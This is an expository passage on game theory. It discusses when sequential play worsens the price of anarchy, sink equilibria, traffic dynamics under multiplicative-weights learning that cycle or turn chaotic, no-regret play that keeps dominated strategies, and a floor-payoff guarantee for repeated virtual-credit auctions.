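Correa and colleagues credit Lucier and colleagues with the result on public projects, where players bid to have their favourite project selected. The last row comes from *Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy and Stability* (da Silva, Miyazawa and colleagues, 2020). In their game, each player chooses one of m buses to a common destination, and each bus collects its passengers in an order fixed in advance. A player's cost is the distance from their stop to the destination along the bus's route. With 100 players and 10 buses, the total length of the players' journeys is at most 21 times the optimum at any Nash equilibrium, but it can be 199 times the optimum if the players move in turn. The longest single journey shows a similar gap, but the total distance the buses drive can be up to n times the optimum in both versions.

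In cost sharing and consensus games, players benefit from making the same choice as others. A good early choice attracts later players, so it is safe to go first. In routing and scheduling, players prefer not to share an option. An early mover may accept a worse option because doing so sends others elsewhere, as in the detour example. Later players may also crowd onto a good option.

This pattern has exceptions. Two or three players in an affine congestion game want to avoid each other, yet taking turns improves their worst ratio. Correa and colleagues also cite a scheduling game in which owners of identical machines compete for valuable jobs. In that game, taking turns lowers the ratio from 2 to about 1.58. Paes Leme and colleagues note that sequential play can be arbitrarily worse even in games with a potential function.

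A more reliable test is whether the outcome depends on the order of moves. If every order gives the same outcome, that outcome is a Nash equilibrium, and the loss can't exceed the price of anarchy. This is the case for machine cost sharing without ties. The order does matter in de Jong and Uetz's two-player example. Player 1 takes B when moving first, but if player 2 moves first, player 2 takes B and player 1 takes A, and this outcome is optimal. A network operator who sets the order could therefore avoid the loss in that game by letting player 2 go first.

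## Play that never settles at an equilibrium

The price of anarchy can also understate the cost of play. Roughgarden points out that a bound on the cost of equilibria is meaningful only if the players reach one. The extension theorem widens the guarantee to include players whose regret vanishes over time, but under some simple ways of playing, players neither reach an equilibrium nor meet that condition, and the cost can rise far above the bound.

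### Best responses that go in circles

Some games have no pure equilibrium. Suppose Ann and Ben each run a stall and choose between two markets. Ann does well next to Ben because she attracts some of his customers, so her cost is 0 when they are together and 1 when apart. Ben's cost is 2 when together and 0 when apart. Whenever they are together, Ben moves away, and whenever they are apart, Ann follows him. They cycle through all four outcomes at an average total cost of 1.5, although the total would be 1 if they stayed apart.

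In *Sink Equilibria and Convergence* (2005), Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta proposed measuring the loss from such play using sink equilibria. A sink equilibrium is a set of outcomes that players never leave when they switch to best responses one at a time, and within which such switches can lead from any outcome to any other. A pure equilibrium is a sink with one outcome if any player who deviated would do worse. Every finite game has at least one sink, even if it has no pure equilibrium.

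Goemans and colleagues define the cost of a sink as the long-run average social cost when a randomly chosen player moves at each step. The price of sinking is the worst sink's cost divided by the optimal cost. For Ann and Ben it is 1.5, the same ratio as at their only Nash equilibrium, in which both toss a coin.

In other games the two ratios are far apart. Suppose each of 100 people can either do a job that pays 1 or enter a contest for a single prize of 1.01. Each entrant picks a number, and the sum of the numbers determines which entrant wins. Anyone who knows the others' choices can pick a number that makes them the winner, so entering is always a best response. Once everybody has moved, all 100 people are in the contest. They keep changing their numbers and never return to work, and together they earn 1.01. The best possible total is 100.01, with 99 people at work and one in the contest,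 so the price of sinking is about 99.

At a Nash equilibrium, each person's expected payoff is at least 1, since they could always get 1 by doing the job. The expected total is therefore at least 100, and the price of anarchy is at most 1.0001. All the equilibria are mixed, and most people work in them because nobody can predict the others' numbers well enough to make the contest attractive.

Goemans and colleagues use a game of this form to show that with n players the price of sinking can be almost n while the price of anarchy is almost 1. The game belongs to the same class as the earlier example of companies building facilities. In this class the price of anarchy is at most 2, and they prove that the price of sinking is at most n + 1. Safari (2005), in *Price of Anarchy*, concludes that the price of anarchy is unrealistic for such a game.

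That conclusion depends on the players being very short-sighted. Each person in the contest earns about 0.01 per round on average and never notices that the job would pay about 100 times as much. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that assuming myopic play is unrealistic in many situations.

Their results for routing are more reassuring. If costs are polynomial, the price of sinking has an upper bound that depends only on the polynomials' degree, even when players send different amounts of traffic and no pure equilibrium exists. A player who switches to a better route can do only limited harm to the others, so a large private gain also lowers the total cost. With linear costs, players who best-respond in random order come within a constant factor of the optimum after a polynomial number of moves, although reaching an equilibrium can take exponentially many. Few researchers have followed up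 the idea, according to *Quality of Non-Convergent Best Response Processes in Multi-Agent Systems through Sink Equilibrium* (2024), which derives further guarantees of this kind.

### Two identical roads

The contest has no pure equilibrium. Players can also fail to reach an equilibrium that is unique, pure and optimal. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras and colleagues consider a nonatomic game with two identical roads. Each user's cost is x^p, where x is the share of traffic on their road. At equilibrium the traffic splits evenly, which is also the optimum, so the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 1.

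The drivers learn by multiplicative weights, one of the most widely studied learning rules. Each driver chooses a road at random, sees what both roads cost that day, and then shifts the odds towards the cheaper one. If x is today's share on the first road, tomorrow's share x′ satisfies

x′/(1 − x′) = [x/(1 − x)] · e^(−a[x^p − (1 − x)^p]).

The effective step size a measures how strongly drivers react. If a is 10 and one road costs 0.1 more than the other, the odds of choosing it fall by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

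Suppose the share on the first road exceeds one half by a small amount δ. The next day, the difference from one half is about (1 − ap/2^p)δ. If a is small, the difference shrinks each day. If a is larger, drivers overshoot and the other road becomes busier, but the difference may still shrink. Once a exceeds 2^(p+1)/p, each overshoot is larger than the last.

With p = 1 and a = 10, for example, traffic that starts with 51 per cent on the first road has 46, 65, 8 and more than 99 per cent there on the next four days. It soon settles into a cycle in which 99.3 per cent of drivers use one road one day and the other the next. Piliouras and colleagues prove that above the threshold, almost every starting split leads to such a two-day cycle. As a grows, nearly everyone ends up on the same road on any given day. Each driver's cost is then close to 1 instead of (1/2)^p, so the average cost approaches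 2^p times the optimum.

| | p = 1 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Step size above which the even split is unstable | 4 | 8 |
| Average cost ÷ optimum when a = 5 | 1.50 | 1 |
| Average cost ÷ optimum when a = 10 | 1.97 | 15.4 |
| Limit of this ratio as a grows | 2 | 16 |
| Highest price of anarchy on any network with costs of this degree | 1.33 | 2.15 |

With p = 4, the change at the threshold is abrupt. Just above a = 8, about 97 per cent of drivers crowd onto one road each day, and the average cost is about 14 times the optimum. Swings can also persist a little below the threshold, depending on how traffic is first split. At a = 7, a starting split of 51 to 49 settles at the even split, but with a start of 80 to 20, each road's share ends up alternating between 94 and 6 per cent.

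#### Unequal roads and chaos

*The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) had already analyzed the linear case, with two roads whose costs are proportional to their traffic. If the roads differ, the equilibrium split is uneven but still optimal, and the traffic behaves in a more complicated way as demand grows. In an example with a 70 to 30 equilibrium split, the traffic alternates between two patterns, then cycles through four, and finally becomes chaotic. Two chaotic sequences can repeatedly come arbitrarily close to each other and then move apart.

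The long-run average share on each road still equals the equilibrium share. A road authority that looked only at yearly averages would think traffic was at equilibrium, even though drivers sat in jams every day.

Projected gradient descent can also be unstable, as multiplicative weights can. Piliouras and colleagues let drivers follow this rule, which lowers a road's share by an amount proportional to its extra cost. One road always costs 2/3. The other costs 2x/3 while its share x is at most 0.7, and its cost rises much faster after that. With a step size of 1, a share of 0.1 on the second road becomes 0.7, then 0.9, then 0.1 again. Li and Yorke proved that a continuous process in one variable with a cycle of three steps also has cycles of every other length and chaotic sequences.

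### Why this does not contradict the no-regret theorem

With p = 1, the swinging drivers approach a ratio of 2, which is above the smoothness bound of 4/3 for nonatomic games with affine costs. The extension theorem doesn't cover these drivers because their regret doesn't vanish.

With p = 1 and a = 10, each driver's average cost is about 0.99. A driver who always used the first road would find it almost full one day and almost empty the next, for an average cost of 0.5. The average regret is therefore about 0.49 per day, and it doesn't shrink over time. Chotibut and colleagues prove that on two roads with proportional costs whose coefficients add up to 1, the long-run average regret equals the total traffic multiplied by the average squared distance from the equilibrium split. Regret is therefore zero if the traffic settles and positive if it keeps swinging.

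Multiplicative weights is a no-regret algorithm only if its steps are small enough for the costs involved or shrink over time. With a fixed step size, the standard theory allows some regret to remain.

### Are smaller steps a remedy?

A possible defense of the price of anarchy is that drivers should react less. An even split is stable when a is below the threshold, and traffic converges to it fastest when a is 2^p/p, half the threshold.

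Piliouras and colleagues answer that drivers would have to know the scale of the system to choose such a step. If the total traffic is N and delays grow with the actual number of cars, the effective step size is about εN^p, where ε is the drivers' learning rate. With p = 4, a learning rate ideal for today's traffic reaches the threshold if traffic grows by 19 per cent. Drivers would need to know both the total traffic and how steeply delays rise, and neither is easy to observe while driving. Piliouras and colleagues also cite work by Bielawski and others in which chaos appears even when groups of drivers learn at different rates.

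Steps that shrink over time don't require this knowledge, but they may take too long to help. For m roads and costs of degree p, Piliouras and colleagues estimate that the usual schedule needs a number of rounds that grows at least as fast as m^(2p) to bring the average cost close to the equilibrium cost. For ten roads and p = 4, m^(2p) is 100 million. Chotibut and colleagues add that the traffic may stay unstable forever if the population keeps growing while the steps shrink.

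These replies are convincing for the model, but less so for real commuters. In the model, every driver learns the cost of both roads each day and reconsiders overnight. If only a random tenth of drivers reconsidered each day, small disturbances would die out for step sizes up to ten times the original threshold. Most students in the Singapore study kept to the same route, which is hard to reconcile with daily swings. The result is more worrying for automatic routing software that reads the same delays and redirects a large share of the traffic at once.

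### No-regret play with strictly dominated strategies

Even when regret vanishes, players may behave unreasonably. Piliouras and colleagues illustrate this with two players and two roads. The cost of using a road equals the number of players on it. On either road, a player may also pay a pointless fee of, for example, 0.4. Paying the fee is strictly dominated, because the same road without it always costs 0.4 less.

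Suppose the players use different roads, swap every day, and always pay the fee. Each has a cost of 1.4 per day. A player who instead stuck to one road without paying the fee would share it every other day, for an average cost of 1.5. Neither player would do better with a fixed strategy, so their alternation is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though both play a strictly dominated strategy every day.

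A proper learning algorithm can produce this behaviour. Each player follows a memorised schedule as long as the costs of all the strategies match a stored list. If any cost ever differs from the list, the player switches permanently to a standard no-regret algorithm. The combined algorithm guarantees vanishing regret against any opponent, and if both players use it, they pay the fee for ever.

The algorithm is contrived, since somebody has to give both players matching schedules in advance. Players using many ordinary learning rules would soon stop paying the fee. But the example shows that the no-regret condition does not exclude irrational play. The condition compares a player's record only with fixed strategies, and in that comparison the benefit of a schedule that keeps the players apart offsets the wasted fee.

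A stricter condition, no swap regret, also requires that no player would have done better by replacing every use of one strategy with another. Here, switching from each road with the fee to the same road without it would save 0.4 a day, so the players have swap regret. Players without swap regret approach the set of correlated equilibria, which never include strictly dominated strategies, but their play still need not settle down. Piliouras and colleagues construct a six-player game in which swap regret vanishes as fast as possible while the players' strategies move chaotically.

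A smoothness bound on total cost still holds here, because it doesn't assume that players are sensible in other respects. The two players' total cost is 2.8 a day and the optimum is 2, so the ratio is 1.4, well within the guarantee of 5/2. An engineer can use the guarantee to bound the total cost of no-regret play, but not to conclude that the players are making good choices.

A bound on total cost also gives little information about what each player could have achieved alone. If ten players all use the same one of two such roads, for instance, the total is still within the 5/2 bound, but each player has a cost of 10. Any of them could have limited their expected cost to 5.5 by tossing a coin to choose a road, whatever the other nine did. No-regret players do at least this well in the long run, but we can't tell whether players did so just from knowing that the total is within the bound.

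### Guarantees that a player can secure alone

Another way to avoid assumptions about equilibrium is to start from what each player can secure. *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction* (Csóka, 2026) applies this idea to a group that repeatedly shares one indivisible resource, such as a laboratory instrument, without real money. Each player starts with a budget of virtual credits. In every round, the highest bidder gets the resource and loses the credits they bid. Credits are worth nothing at the end, so their only use is to win later rounds.

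Each player's value for the resource varies randomly from round to round, independently of the other players' values. For a player who starts with a share α of all the credits, Csóka defines a floor equal to the average of v·r^(1/α − 1), where v is the player's value in a round and r is the fraction of that player's possible values that are lower, with ties broken at random. If n players have equal budgets, r^(n − 1) is the probability that this player has the highest r in the round. The floor is then the average value the player would get if each round went to the player with the highest r.

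Suppose ten laboratories have equal budgets, and each urgently needs the same microscope on one day in ten, at random, and has no use for it on other days. If they took turns, each would get the microscope on a day it needed it about once in 100 days. The floor for each laboratory is about 6.5 such days in 100. The ten floors add up to about 65 days, which is how often at least one laboratory needs the microscope, so no plan could give every laboratory more.

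Csóka proves that over many rounds, each player can secure an average payoff arbitrarily close to the floor, even if all the others share information and collude against that player. To do so, the player needs to know only their own distribution of values, their share of the remaining credits and the number of rounds left. If values are bounded, the total shortfall over T rounds grows no faster than √T.

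The first-price rule makes the worst case easier to analyse. When a player loses a round, the opponents spend exactly the highest of their bids, so a group of opponents can do the player exactly as much harm as one opponent with their combined budget. Under a second-price rule, two opponents who both outbid the player would raise the price for each other and spend more credits than a single opponent would.

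The bound of 1.283 limits the factor by which another way of allocating the resource could improve every player's payoff. Csóka uses this measure rather than the sum of payoffs because nothing shows how one player's urgency compares with another's. Csóka had earlier proved that no allocation rule can give every player more than 1.283 times their floor. At any Nash equilibrium, each player gets at least roughly their floor, since they could otherwise switch to the strategy that secures it. In the long run, therefore, no other allocation can improve every player's equilibrium payoff by more than 28.3 per cent.

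The same limit applies without an equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least their floor. Players who all use the securing strategy meet this condition, even if some could do better by bidding differently. The guarantee is narrower than an ordinary price of anarchy in one respect, because it rules out only plans that would help everyone by that much. Another plan might still double one laboratory's useful days at the expense of the rest.
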